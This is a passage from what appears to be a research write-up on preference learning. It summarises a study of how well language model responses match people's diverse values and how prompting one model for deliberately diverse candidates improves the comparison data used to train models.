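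Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tried a simple form of targeting at scale. In one of their examples, a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if the model offers only secular replies, people's choices among them can't reveal this difference. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and collected responses from 21 language models to the same 60 everyday prompts. People's values varied widely within every country, while the models' English responses matched only 41% of the preferences.

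The usual way to get candidate responses is to sample a model several times independently. Sets of four such responses included at least one that expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, and at least one that emphasised economic and physical security in 30%. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four responses that represent diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. All four training methods they tested, including DPO, learned people's different values better from these candidates than from responses sampled independently from 21 models. The researchers used this approach to collect 233,319 comparisons, 44% of which have written explanations. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so researchers can see how different people choose between the same answers.

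Targeting brings back some of the mismatch that the distortion results show can be harmful, because responses written to be diverse no longer follow the reference policy's distribution. The harm should usually be small, since a kind of response that is 15 times as common in the data as under the reference policy has a log density ratio of only 2.7. Leaving that kind of response out would mean learning nothing about the people who prefer it.
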